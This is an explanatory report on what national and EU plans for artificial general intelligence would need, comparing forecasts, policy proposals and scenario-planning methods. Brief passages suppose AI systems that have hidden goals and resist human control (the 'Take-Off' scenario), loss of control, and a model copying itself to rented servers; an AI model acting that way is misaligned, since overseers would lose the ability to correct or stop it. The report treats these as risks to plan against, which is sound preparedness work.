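# What national and EU preparedness plans for artificial general intelligence would need to contain

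## What an AGI preparedness plan is and why Europe is discussing one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. An AGI preparedness plan is a government's coordinated set of measures for the possible arrival of such systems. Each measure has an owner, a budget and a trigger, meaning an observable event, agreed in advance, that starts the measure. The European Union has no such plan, and there is no sign of one in Germany, its largest member state.

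Calls for an AGI preparedness plan are recent. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institutes RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, reviewed about 300 sources and concluded that Europe was underprepared. At the EU's 2025 budget conference, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, recalled that when governments negotiated the current budget "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but she now expected that the following year.

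In August 2026 Bitkom, an association of more than 2,000 digital companies, made the case for preparedness to the German government in *Make AGI preparedness a national priority*. It added a reason that does not depend on forecasts. In mid-June the US government had barred all foreign nationals from two leading AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and their developer, Anthropic, shut both down at short notice. Bitkom's members would gain from several of the measures it recommends, including simpler rules for data centres, but that does not change what happened in June.

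### What counts as AGI

Several related terms can be confused with AGI. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not it meets a definition of AGI. "General-purpose AI", a legal category in the EU's AI Act, covers any model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which is a much less demanding standard than AGI.

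AGI itself has no agreed definition. Negele and colleagues sort the rival ones by four milestones, according to the kind of human work that AI would have to match:

1. AI research. AI systems do machine-learning research better than most human experts. Progress could then speed up sharply, because each generation of models would help to build the next. A system might get this far and still be unable to do anyone else's job.
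2. Science. AI systems match or exceed people at every part of research that needs no hands, such as reading the literature, forming hypotheses, planning experiments and telling humans how to run them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has this in mind when he writes of a "country of geniuses in a datacentre".
3. Cognitive work. AI systems handle the complex desk work of the whole economy, including tasks that rest on know-how nobody has written down.
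4. All work, physical work included. The AI company OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", which arguably puts it here.

Negele and colleagues base their working definition of AGI on cognitive work, but "most" such work is a lower threshold than the "all or almost all" cognitive tasks in the definition Bitkom uses.

The milestones could be years apart. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, so AI may well master research on AI and mathematics long before it can be trusted with a mid-sized firm's accounts. In late November 2026 Inc. Russia reported that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The proof had passed a series of independent technical checks, but the institute that offers a prize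 for it had not yet recognised it. If the proof holds up, anyone who thinks of AGI as a brilliant scientist has grounds to say that it has arrived, but the proof is little evidence that AI can replace office staff, which is what others mean by AGI.

Governments do not need to settle that argument. Automated AI research would matter first to the officials who track the technology, because their forecasts would become outdated faster. Automated desk work would concern the finance and labour ministries, and capable robots would concern industry and the armed forces. Governments that wait for "AGI" as a single event would probably start some measures too late and others too early.

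### When it might arrive

Negele and colleagues consider it plausible that AGI, as they define it, will emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of machines outperforming humans at every task at about 25 per cent by the early 2030s and 50 per cent by the 2040s. They also cite trends in the inputs to AI. Since 2020, the compute (specialised chips and data centres) used to train the leading models has grown about fivefold a year and the data 3.6-fold, while better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given result roughly every eight months. They looked for a bottleneck that would make near-term AGI implausible and found none.

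They found no obstacle, but they do not claim that AGI is likely by any particular date. They also take seriously the view in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, that today's systems have conceptual gaps that may take several paradigm shifts to close. They stopped reviewing new literature in November 2025.

Forecasters have since produced new figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The online platform Metaculus pools its users' predictions. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the widely read scenario AI 2027, forecast a narrower event, the automation of programming.

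| Forecast | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo), spring 2026 | AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, late October 2026 | One system that passes a fixed set of tests, some of them physical | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | A commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
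| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Much of the gap between the top and bottom rows comes from differing definitions. The AI research milestone involves an AI that replaces programmers, while the institute's definition covers all desk work and also caps the cost. Definitions also help explain why the Metaculus median falls almost twenty years before that of the experts, even though the Metaculus question includes robotics, which ought to make it harder. The Metaculus criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies for a prediction market, include a two-hour conversation in which judges try to catch the machine out. A system could pass any fixed list of tests years before it beats strong professionals in every desk job.

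Forecasts also depend on when they are made. The institute closed its survey in May, and the Metaculus forecast has moved since. On the same question, which Anthony (2020) opened as *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the median was June 2033 in October 2025 and, according to Bitkom, still early 2033 in early July 2026. Less than four months later, it was November 2030. The median is a poor basis for a budget because it can move by more than two years within a few months.

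In its August follow-up, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI Futures made clear that its figures now apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group estimated that events were running at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in AI 2027. At 75 per cent of that speed, automated programming would arrive in mid-2027. One of the three forecasters was more cautious and gave automated programming a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030.

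Forecasters' track records do not show who is right about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found the two groups about equally accurate. Some evidence suggests that experts underestimate short-term progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, and a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Inc. Russia reported that in November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent, though he works for a company that is trying to build it.

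### How likely is likely enough

In the slowest forecast in the table, the institute's experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 per cent and, if it comes at all, the chance that it comes by 2039 at 25 per cent. Multiplying the two gives about a one in five chance of AGI by 2039. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two separate questions, but it comes from the more sceptical end of the range and uses a demanding definition of AGI.

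Even a one-in-five chance can justify preparation. Governments maintain flood defences and vaccine stocks against events they think unlikely in any given year, because the damage would be large and the protection has to be in place beforehand. Negele and colleagues similarly argue that preparation for early AGI keeps much of its value if progress slows, whereas preparation for late AGI leaves Europe exposed if progress does not slow. This argument is stronger for funding a team of analysts than for spending hundreds of billions of euros on data centres, as Europe might do. They concede that such spending could prove wasteful if the technology changes direction. No single probability therefore determines whether planning makes sense. A small chance of AGI is enough to justify a cheap measure with a long lead time, but an expensive measure that governments can put off needs a larger one.

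Policymakers will have to make some decisions before forecasters agree. The next seven-year EU budget, for example, runs from 2028 to 2034, well into the window that Negele and colleagues describe.

### How a plan differs from a strategy, a law and a risk register

Suppose a foreign government cuts Europe off from the AI systems that its hospitals, banks and ministries rely on. A preparedness plan has to specify what a hospital would switch to immediately and who would pay for it. These decisions fall outside risk registers, AI strategies and the AI Act. In a risk register, officials would list the event with an estimate of its likelihood and severity, and perhaps name the department concerned. An AI strategy would set aims and funding, for instance for European models and wider use of AI in industry, which might reduce the disruption some years later. The AI Act places duties on the companies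 that develop and deploy AI, such as assessing the risks of the most powerful models, but it does not oblige a foreign provider to keep serving Europe.

Such a plan also has to rank conflicting aims. Negele and colleagues found that the EU's AI strategies, which cover areas from data access to computing centres, are spread across several Commission departments with limited coordination. They want a plan to state which objectives will sometimes give way to others. The Strategic Compass, the EU's main guidance on security and defence, does not treat AGI as a distinct challenge. A strategy could in principle become a plan if it also set out who is responsible for each action, what conditions would trigger it, and shared assumptions about where AI is heading.

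### Who would have to act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, runs the common programmes and enforces many of the rules. The EU AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act but has no mandate for defence or national security. The European Council brings together the heads of state or government of the 27 member states and sets the EU's political direction. The European Parliament passes laws together with the Council of the European Union, a separate body made up of national ministers. Much of Europe's defence planning takes place through NATO, a military alliance outside the EU that includes the United States, Canada and 23 of the 27 member states.

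National governments control their armed forces, intelligence services and police, along with most taxation and welfare spending. The EU controls trade policy, competition rules and much of single-market law, including the AI Act, though voting rules limit how fast it can use some of its powers.

### What a plan has to join

An AGI plan would cover the economy, military capability and international stability. If machines could do all the work that people do at lower cost, the supply of labour would no longer limit growth, and countries that own such machines could outgrow the rest and set the terms on which others use them. Economists disagree widely about how much growth to expect. Daron Acemoglu of MIT puts the gain from AI at 1.1 to 1.6 per cent of GDP over ten years, while Negele and colleagues report that others foresee growth well above 10 per cent a year. AI could also speed up military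 planning and make large fleets of autonomous weapons practical, although inventions have rarely overturned the balance of power on their own. International stability would suffer if states came to believe that a rival was about to gain a lasting lead, because they would then have a motive to act first, with export controls, cyberattacks on data centres or, in the extreme case, war.

A measure that helps in one of these fields can harm another. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers use to make the most advanced chips. If Washington restricted the sale of AI chips to Europe, European governments could threaten to withhold ASML's machines until deliveries resumed. This might secure the chips and a good deal of economic growth, but it would threaten the country whose security guarantees Europe depends on while Russia is waging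 a land war on the continent. Negele and colleagues write that a plan must address this option, but they leave open when it would help and when it would only escalate the dispute.

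## The plans and proposals published so far

Negele and colleagues deliberately leave the ASML question open. Their only recommendation is that the President of the European Commission should commission an AGI Preparedness Report, whose authors would work out the answers. Other groups published more specific proposals in 2026. Most concern computing capacity, investment and access to foreign AI systems, and few touch on defence, emergencies or the welfare state.

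### How prepared Europe is

Negele and colleagues base their recommendation on a test of preparedness with three parts.

- **Strategic awareness** is a government's ability to follow frontier AI and turn what it learns into decisions. Officials have to track what the models can do, study their effects on society, assess threats such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and find out how far competitors have got.
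- **Competitive position and leverage.** Position covers models, compute, data, capital, energy and talent, as well as how widely firms and public services use AI. Leverage means control over something other countries need, such as ASML's machines or access to the EU's single market. It only counts if Europe could use it in a crisis, when the other side might retaliate.
- **Robust strategies** have clear priorities, enough money and coordination between the EU and national governments. Officials can also revise them quickly if AI develops differently from what they assumed.

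A government without strategic awareness may miss a dangerous capability or build the wrong data centres. A government that is well informed but has no leverage can foresee a problem but do little about it. Without a coherent strategy, ministries pursue separate aims and nobody settles the trade-offs between them.

Europe was behind in AI models, computing power and investment. In 2025 its best models trailed the US and Chinese leaders by six to twelve months. It hosted about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, and EU start-ups attracted 6 per cent of global venture funding for AI. The EU had announced a €200 billion investment programme, InvestAI, but only about €7 billion of that was new public money.

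The EU AI Office has since convened an Expert Forum on Frontier AI, which brought together more than 100 participants in April 2026. It published their findings in July, and the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises them. The experts warned that the next one to two years could be decisive. According to the Italian trade publication Agenda Digitale's *Intelligenza artificiale, la via per la sovranità secondo l'AI Office* (2026), the forum's report again put Europe's share at about 5 per cent of AI compute and 6 per cent of venture funding. These shares match the earlier ones so closely that they may come from the same data. The commercial figures are more recent, with the two leading AI developers, neither of them European, having combined annualised revenue of about $60 billion in spring 2026. All European frontier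 developers together earned about 1 per cent of what their US counterparts did.

About two-thirds of the assessment by Negele and colleagues concerns competitive position and leverage. It does not test whether unemployment insurance could absorb a wave of redundancies, or whether crisis centres could handle a large AI accident, so it supports a narrower conclusion than "Europe is not prepared". Europe could catch up on every indicator in the assessment and still be unable to cope with either event.

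### A report on the Draghi model

The AGI Preparedness Report would have to answer three questions.

1. How can Europe capture the economic benefits of AGI while remaining sovereign? Its authors would have to decide which uses of AI need full European control, where Europe can accept dependence with guarantees, and where ordinary purchasing is enough.
2. How can Europe prepare its institutions and societies for rapid change? This covers monitoring, protection against AI-enabled attacks, support for displaced workers and the loss of tax on wages. It also covers the point at which governments should switch to faster procedures, for instance when AI models can work on their own for a month at a time.
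3. How can Europe strengthen international stability, security and shared prosperity? Europe would need a view of the world order it wants. The options range from leaving AGI to the market to a single international project or a global pause beyond agreed levels of risk.

Negele and colleagues set five conditions for the report. The lead author needs technical credibility, the highest political standing and the freedom to reach uncomfortable conclusions. A small team of leading experts should do the research, if necessary on several times the normal EU salary and without the usual balance of nationalities. The team should base its analysis on the best available evidence and be open about uncertainty. It should finish within six months, and the report should go to the European Council at a dedicated event, so that national leaders can endorse it and start negotiating.

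The team is supposed to include specialists who currently work at frontier AI companies, which could undermine the condition that the lead author be free of industry pressure. Those companies would have a direct interest in what the report recommended on data centres, regulation and public contracts.

The model for this is the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank. Draghi had the Commission President's backing, eleven Commission specialists and advice from prominent academics. He proposed measures that governments disliked, including much higher investment and less national autonomy, and said who should carry them out. Negele and colleagues credit the report with changing how EU institutions discuss and measure competitiveness. They would go further than Draghi in dividing tasks between the EU and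 its member states, because national governments control many decisions about AGI.

What happened to Draghi's report is also the best argument against commissioning another. A year after its publication, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of his 383 recommendations (11.2 per cent), according to the Draghi Observatory and Implementation Index, which the Brussels think tank EPIC launched in September 2025 and describes in *Competitiveness the European Way* (2026). That month, Draghi said that Europe "finds itself in an even more difficult situation", as Agence Europe reported in *Mario Draghi reiterates his call for acceleration of investment and simplification*, and he blamed this partly on the EU's slowness to act.

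The count of 43 is harsh because it leaves out half-finished measures, treats minor and major recommendations alike, and covers only one year, when EU policy often takes several. But speed is essential in preparing for AGI, since a plan that took five years to carry out could be completed after AGI had already arrived.

Negele and colleagues cite the count themselves but still want a report, for three reasons. The first is the risk of spending heavily on the wrong data centres, with little time left to correct course. That is a good reason to study such an investment before making it, but not to delay hiring analysts. They also acknowledge that better strategic awareness depends mainly on political will. Governments already have ideas to choose from. *AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations, for example, contains twenty policy options written with five possible courses of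 AI development in mind.

Their next reason is that AGI would affect economic, security, social and foreign policy at once, so somebody has to weigh the trade-offs between them. This is the most convincing of the three, because no single ministry could settle a question like the one about ASML. A report can set out such a choice for heads of government, but they can still adopt the easy parts and leave the rest.

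The last reason is that technical details matter. AI companies long improved their models mainly by using more compute in training. They now also let models use more compute while working on a task, which could change what Europe needs to build and what it can regulate. Policymakers need expert advice on such shifts, but frequent shifts would quickly make a one-off report out of date. This reason therefore better supports a permanent team that keeps revising its analysis.

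None of these reasons explains why governments would carry out more of an AGI report than they did of Draghi's. They might well carry out less, because more of the measures would touch defence and taxation, where national governments guard their powers. In the foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI*, former prime ministers Tony Blair, Sanna Marin and Matteo Renzi are more hopeful. They write that domestic politics often hinder European action, but that leaders have won elections on platforms both pro-nation and pro-Europe. On balance, a report makes sense for expensive decisions that are hard to reverse, as long as governments start the inexpensive measures without waiting for it.

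Independent experts have already tried something similar without a mandate, in *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026). The contributors include Margrethe Vestager, a former executive vice-president of the Commission, and Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics. The group met several of the conditions that Negele and colleagues set: it had prominent members, outside expertise and independence, and it finished in about five months, between May and September. It also limited the influence of industry. Experts from companies could comment on drafts, but they had no vote or veto, and the other contributors did not have to act on their comments.

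No government or EU institution commissioned the group's strategy, so none has to respond to it. The strategy is also narrower than an AGI Preparedness Report would be, because it omits military AI and the distribution of the gains from AI, among other topics. On 30 November 2026 the Commission President's adviser Jim Hagemann Snabe gave her a different kind of report, a blueprint for AI in industry. It concentrates on wider use in six sectors, as IO+ reported in *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026).

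### What industry wants from Germany

Bitkom calls on the German government to act before the end of 2026. It wants the government's AI Task Force, or a similar body, to take charge of the big strategic questions about AGI. It also makes six recommendations, which it calls a minimum.

1. **Data centres.** Germany should speed up permits, provide sites and grid connections, and set aside special zones for data centres. Bitkom cites two studies that foresee investment falling short by tens of billions of euros, one by 2028 and the other by 2030, even if nobody trains a frontier model in Germany.
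2. **Venture capital.** German AI start-ups raised €13.2 billion between 2013 and 2024, against €470 billion in the United States. Bitkom wants more closely integrated European capital markets and more money from institutional investors.
3. **Data.** Germany should press for a looser, more risk-based version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and should release public-sector data faster. In a Bitkom survey, 69 per cent of German companies said that data protection rules made it hard to train AI models on enough good data.
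4. **Public money.** By Bitkom's calculation, the federal government plans to spend just over €1 billion on non-military AI out of a total budget of €555 billion. Bitkom wants it to spend far more and to become a major customer for AI.
5. **Talent.** The government should fund AI courses at every level, from doctorates to training for the whole workforce, and speed up immigration for leading experts.
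6. **State expertise.** Ministries should hire more AI specialists, and the AI security institute that Germany plans should have the money and flexibility to attract top researchers.

These recommendations are mainly about competitiveness, though the last is about the state's own knowledge. In its analysis, Bitkom also warns of autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. Yet it recommends nothing on defence or diplomacy, and the only help it proposes for workers is training. A government could carry out all six recommendations and still have no arrangements for a hospital that loses access to its AI system overnight.

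Bitkom's members would benefit from much of this. Bitkom refers readers to its earlier or separate position papers for details on data centres, start-up funding and the security institute. AGI seems to have added urgency to these demands more than it has changed them. They could still be good policy, and Bitkom argues that they would help Germany's economy even if AI progress slowed sharply.

The Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group, by contrast, oppose any weakening of existing legislation. Their joint statement of November 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, would let low-risk uses of AI advance quickly but calls for stronger testing and human oversight for highly autonomous systems and for uses that are hard to reverse. They agree with Bitkom that the state needs its own experts to evaluate AI independently of the companies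 that develop it.

### Whether to build frontier AI or secure access to it

The proposals disagree most sharply over how Europe should get the most capable AI. Bitkom wants Germany and Europe to develop their own, arguing that otherwise the United States or China will largely settle questions about AI for Germany. Von der Leyen has expressed a similar worry, saying that if Europe has to rely on foreign AI, "our progress will be at the mercy ..." (Yeni Şafak, *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*).

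Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues (2026) doubt that Europe can still compete in large language models. They make their case in *Europe 2031*, a fictional account of the years to 2031 that they call "disciplined imagination, not a prediction". In 2027 Germany and France propose to require European-only AI for critical public services. A powerful open-weight model, which anyone with enough compute can run, then sets off a wave of ransomware attacks, and the organisations that switched early to weaker European systems cannot defend themselves. In 2029 the US government begins rationing frontier AI by country and halves the compute most of Europe gets from American cloud companies. EU governments fail to agree on retaliation. A year later, the leading US AI company is buying struggling European carmakers and turning their plants into robot factories, while unemployment and French debt climb.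 The story ends with an American ultimatum over control of ASML.

The authors draw five recommendations from the story:

- Invest on a huge scale in energy, chips and data centres, together with US companies, on terms that keep the facilities under European jurisdiction and guarantee access to frontier AI.
- Form a small coalition with other middle powers, meaning technologically advanced states such as Canada, Japan and South Korea that do not lead frontier AI development.
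- Follow Denmark's labour-market model, in which companies can change their workforce easily while the state supports and retrains those who lose their jobs.
- Concentrate on robotics and industrial AI, where Europe still has strengths.
- Offer voters a positive vision of AI, which the authors say they have not attempted themselves.

Part of the scenario, in which the US government restricts its allies' access to AI, soon came true. The authors last updated their website's guide to the scenario on 11 June 2026, and within days Washington barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The later steps depend on separate guesses about ransomware, votes among EU governments and the fate of the car industry, and the June order is little evidence for or against those. ARY News, in *Europe's viral doomsday scenario explained*, quoted Nicolás Casares, a Spanish member of the European Parliament,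 as saying that parts of the scenario could happen but that the authors were exaggerating somewhat to attract attention.

Frederike makes a more fundamental criticism in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*. She argues that *Europe 2031* dramatises the mistake of dismissing a dangerous scenario that turns out to be real, but ignores the mistake of committing to one that does not happen. The criticism matters most for the largest recommendation. Juijn and colleagues want tens of gigawatts of computing capacity in Europe and consider its present efforts ten to a hundred times too small. If AI progress stalled, taxpayers could be paying for some of that capacity for years. Reforming the labour market or forming a coalition would cost much less if the scenario proved wrong.

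*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* also puts access first, on the grounds that a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive. But it still proposes heavy spending on infrastructure. Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026) lists the strategy's main proposals: €100 billion from Europe and €1.5 trillion from private investors to raise Europe's share of global compute from 5 to 15 per cent by 2030, an alliance of member states to secure the AI supply chain, and crisis plans that cover AI threats.

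The Expert Forum wanted Europe to pursue both routes. Its members named computing infrastructure and the energy to run it as the most urgent priorities for the next two years, and some wanted public money for a few risky investments in new kinds of AI. They also warned against equating sovereignty with self-sufficiency. According to Agenda Digitale, they consider Europe sovereign if it can use frontier models wherever they come from, choose between providers, check how the systems operate in Europe, and keep a share of the value they create. By that standard, Europe can buy American AI as long as no single supplier can cut it off, a condition that looks much harder to meet after June 2026.

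The Commission's AI Office plans to rank the forum's recommendations and work with others to implement them, but the Commission says the report does not reflect its official position. According to Agenda Digitale's *Frontier AI in UE, la strada per la sovranità* (2026), the forum included nine European AI developers, about forty experts from businesses and investors, and large non-European developers.

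### Which parts of a plan the proposals cover

The proposals agree that Europe has little time, but they are not independent. Daan Juijn and Michiel Bakker co-wrote both the RAND Europe study and *Europe 2031*. Maximilian Negele, the study's first author, also co-wrote a summary of the Expert Forum's first meeting, and 53 participants endorsed the summary. Bitkom cites all three works to support its own case. A warning that appears in several of these documents may therefore reflect the judgement of only one group.

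They also leave the same gaps. Negele and colleagues raise questions about all nine components in the table below but leave the answers to the report they want. The other four proposals make recommendations, mostly about compute and access. None of their main recommendations concerns the armed forces. Only Juijn and colleagues propose income support for people who lose their jobs to AI, and they do not explain how governments would pay for it if wage tax revenue fell. A dash in the table means that a component is not among the main recommendations, although the proposal may discuss it elsewhere.

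| Component of a plan | Bitkom | Expert Forum | *Europe 2031* | *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing measures under uncertainty | Task force to analyse scenarios | – | – | – |
| Monitoring | Security institute, more expert staff | More capacity in institutions | – | Frontier AI expertise in EU institutions |
| Access to AI systems | – | Use of Europe's leverage, trusted partners | Guarantees from US providers, middle-power coalition | Guaranteed access to foreign frontier AI |
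| Computing capacity | Faster permits, special zones | Compute and energy within two years | Tens of gigawatts in Europe | 15 per cent of global compute by 2030 |
| Jobs and taxes | Training only | – | Retraining and income support | Distribution of gains left out |
| Defence | – | – | – | Military AI left out |
| Emergencies | – | – | – | AI threats in crisis plans |
| International stability | – | – | Mediation between the US and China | – |
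| Division between the EU and member states | Coordinate with the EU, but act alone where possible | – | Small coalition led by the Netherlands, Germany and France | Objectives for both levels |

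## Choosing measures when the future of AI is uncertain

The task force that Bitkom proposes would need a method for using scenarios to choose measures. Two planners with the same budget and the same fears can choose very different measures depending on their method. One might estimate how likely and how harmful each risk is, and prepare for the risks at the top of the ranking. The other might describe a range of futures, assess every measure in each, and keep the measures that work in most of them.

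### Ranking risks by likelihood and impact

Most government preparations for AI follow the first planner's method of ranking events by expected damage, according to Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. In its simplest form, the method multiplies an event's cost by its probability. An event that would cost €100 billion counts as €1 billion of expected damage if it has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and as €20 billion if it has a 20 per cent chance. Long records help to narrow down the probability of floods, but serious forecasts for AGI lie about twenty years apart, so its ranking would depend mostly on whose forecast the planner used.

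Some official rankings exclude such risks. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment, which underlies the country's public risk register, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. The public register treats AI as a chronic problem rather than a possible sudden crisis.

Britain's pandemic planning shows the danger of preparing for too narrow a range of scenarios. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The *Module 1 report* of the public inquiry into Covid-19 (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". In 2019 the official worst case for influenza was 820,000 deaths, while the scenario for a new infectious disease, modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, involved 200. Officials had no scenario for a pandemic caused by a new virus other than influenza.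 As a result, nobody gave enough thought to what such a pandemic would require, such as testing and contact tracing that could be expanded quickly.

Hallett agrees that officials were right to rank influenza as the greatest pandemic risk, and she thinks it still is. They were wrong to assume that one scenario could represent all pandemics, and a more accurate ranking would not have corrected that. She wants planners to give less weight to likelihood and to use several scenarios for each risk.

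Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that her unit did not have the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic. Instead, the system relied on quickly adapting existing capabilities once an emergency began. Any AI plan should answer her objection, because each additional scenario takes up the time of already scarce staff.

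Officials had also failed to assess the side effects of their own countermeasures. British GDP fell by 25 per cent between February and April 2020, partly because of a lockdown whose effects no risk assessment had examined. An AI plan could repeat this mistake if it listed emergency measures, such as shutting down data centres, without identifying what else would stop functioning.

### Scenarios without probabilities

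The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes a set of possible AI futures without assigning them likelihoods. It is a tool for planning under deep uncertainty, when planners know neither the full range of outcomes nor their probabilities, and more data would not resolve the uncertainty.

The office built the scenarios from six factors that are both important and uncertain: the capability of AI, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and cooperation between states. Each factor has a scale from 1 to 5. An earlier version, from 2023, had five factors, whose extremes gave 32 possible combinations. The office discarded those that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The updated set also has five:

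- **Slow Burn.** Progress slows, organisations give AI little autonomy, and defences contain most of the harm.
- **Open Frontier.** Progress slows as well, but open-weight models almost catch up with the best closed ones, and misuse becomes widespread.
- **Augmented Growth.** AI can do most of what a remote worker does. People still supervise most tasks, and the economy booms.
- **Transformation Economy.** AI is about as capable as in Augmented Growth, but it displaces a large share of office workers, and most of the profits go abroad.
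- **Take-Off.** From 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some have hidden goals and resist human control.

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2. A government that tracked only the progress of the best models could not tell which of these futures it was in, although it would need much stronger cyber defences in one than in the other.

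The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see what difference it makes. Other organisations have written scenarios too, including the four in the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. But someone still has to test possible measures against the scenarios and decide which to keep.

### Twenty options for five futures

The Centre for Future Generations did this for Europe. Its five futures overlap with the British ones but put more emphasis on geopolitics.

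- **Plateau.** AI improves steadily but with diminishing returns. Europe narrows the gap, open-weight models spread, and misuse is the main danger.
- **Big AI.** Progress continues at its current pace, and a few companies control the best systems. They can restrict access or dictate terms.
- **Arms Race.** The United States and China compete for the lead, tighten export controls and neglect safety. Europe comes under pressure to choose a side.
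- **Diplomacy.** A serious incident, or credible evidence of catastrophic risk, leads governments to negotiate safety standards and perhaps a pause.
- **Takeoff.** AI systems fully automate their own research and development, and each generation speeds up the next.

Seven members of the centre's staff assessed a longlist of more than forty measures. They gave each measure 1 to 3 points for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty. They did not score robustness across futures numerically, although it was the purpose of the exercise. They noted in which futures each measure would be especially valuable and in which it might backfire. They also said how confident they were in recommending each measure, and each of them picked a top ten. If three or more saw serious risks from a measure in a particular future, they flagged it as potentially controversial, but it could stay on the list.

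Twenty options remained, in three groups called Build, Defend and Lead. An asterisk marks the six the centre rates as very urgent. The last two columns summarise its notes on robustness.

| Group | Option | Most useful in | Least useful in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | A unified EU capital market* | Big AI, Arms Race | Plateau |
| Build | Agencies for high-risk research, modelled on the US agency ARPA | Arms Race | Plateau |
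| Build | More AI experts in government* | Takeoff, Arms Race | Plateau |
| Build | Common rules for deploying AI across the EU | Plateau, Big AI | Arms Race |
| Build | Special zones with fast permits for data centres* | Arms Race, Takeoff | Plateau |
| Build | Plans for a fall in taxes on wages | Takeoff | Plateau |
| Defend | AI-powered cyber defence* | Arms Race, Takeoff | Plateau |
| Defend | High-security data centres | Arms Race, Takeoff | Plateau |
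| Defend | Research to make models harder to misuse* | Plateau | Big AI |
| Defend | More leverage from Europe's chip industry | Arms Race, Big AI | Plateau |
| Defend | Less dependence on others for energy, materials and security | Arms Race | Plateau, Diplomacy |
| Defend | Tools for public debate, AI skills for citizens | Plateau, Big AI | Arms Race |
| Defend | Industries that AI powers need as partners | Big AI | Takeoff |
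| Lead | Clearer and simpler digital regulation | Big AI, Plateau | Takeoff |
| Lead | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a global baseline | Big AI, Diplomacy | Takeoff |
| Lead | Basic research on AI safety* | Arms Race | Plateau |
| Lead | Technology for verifying international agreements | Arms Race, Diplomacy | Plateau |
| Lead | "CERN for AI", a jointly run research institution | Arms Race, Diplomacy | Plateau |
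| Lead | Partnerships with middle powers | Arms Race, Big AI | Takeoff |
| Lead | International science programmes that use AI | Diplomacy, Plateau | No ranking |

Twelve of the twenty options are least useful in Plateau, so the list leans towards futures in which AI advances quickly or the great powers clash over it. The centre expects every option to help at least somewhat in every future, and none of its robustness notes describes a future in which an option would do harm. That seems optimistic for the largest options. A CERN for AI needs computing power on the scale of the leading companies, and the centre warns that a smaller version would achieve little, so governments could not start with a cheap version and wait to see which future they were in. Special data centre zones, by contrast, come close to a no-regret measure, one that helps in most plausible futures and does little harm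 in the rest, because the public pays little if no investor turns up.

The centre also warns governments against picking individual options, because many depend on one another. For example, the CERN for AI would need the computing capacity that the special zones are supposed to attract. The evaluators scored each option separately, and the centre acknowledges that its method does not capture how the options interact. A finance minister who can afford only eight of the twenty can therefore use the scores to see which are urgent, but not to work out which eight would still work without the rest.

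All seven evaluators work for the organisation that wrote the scenarios and helped to produce the study behind much of the longlist. Outsiders might have kept different measures, so the resulting list is best read as a well-organised set of candidates.

### From crises to state capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues address a narrower problem, sudden AI crises, with a more formal method called capability-based planning. In this method, which comes from defence and homeland security, officials ask what the state must be able to do across many possible emergencies. For example, nobody can say how likely it is that an unreleased AI model will copy itself to rented servers, but officials can find out now who would notice, which agency would take charge and whether anyone has the legal power to order a shutdown.

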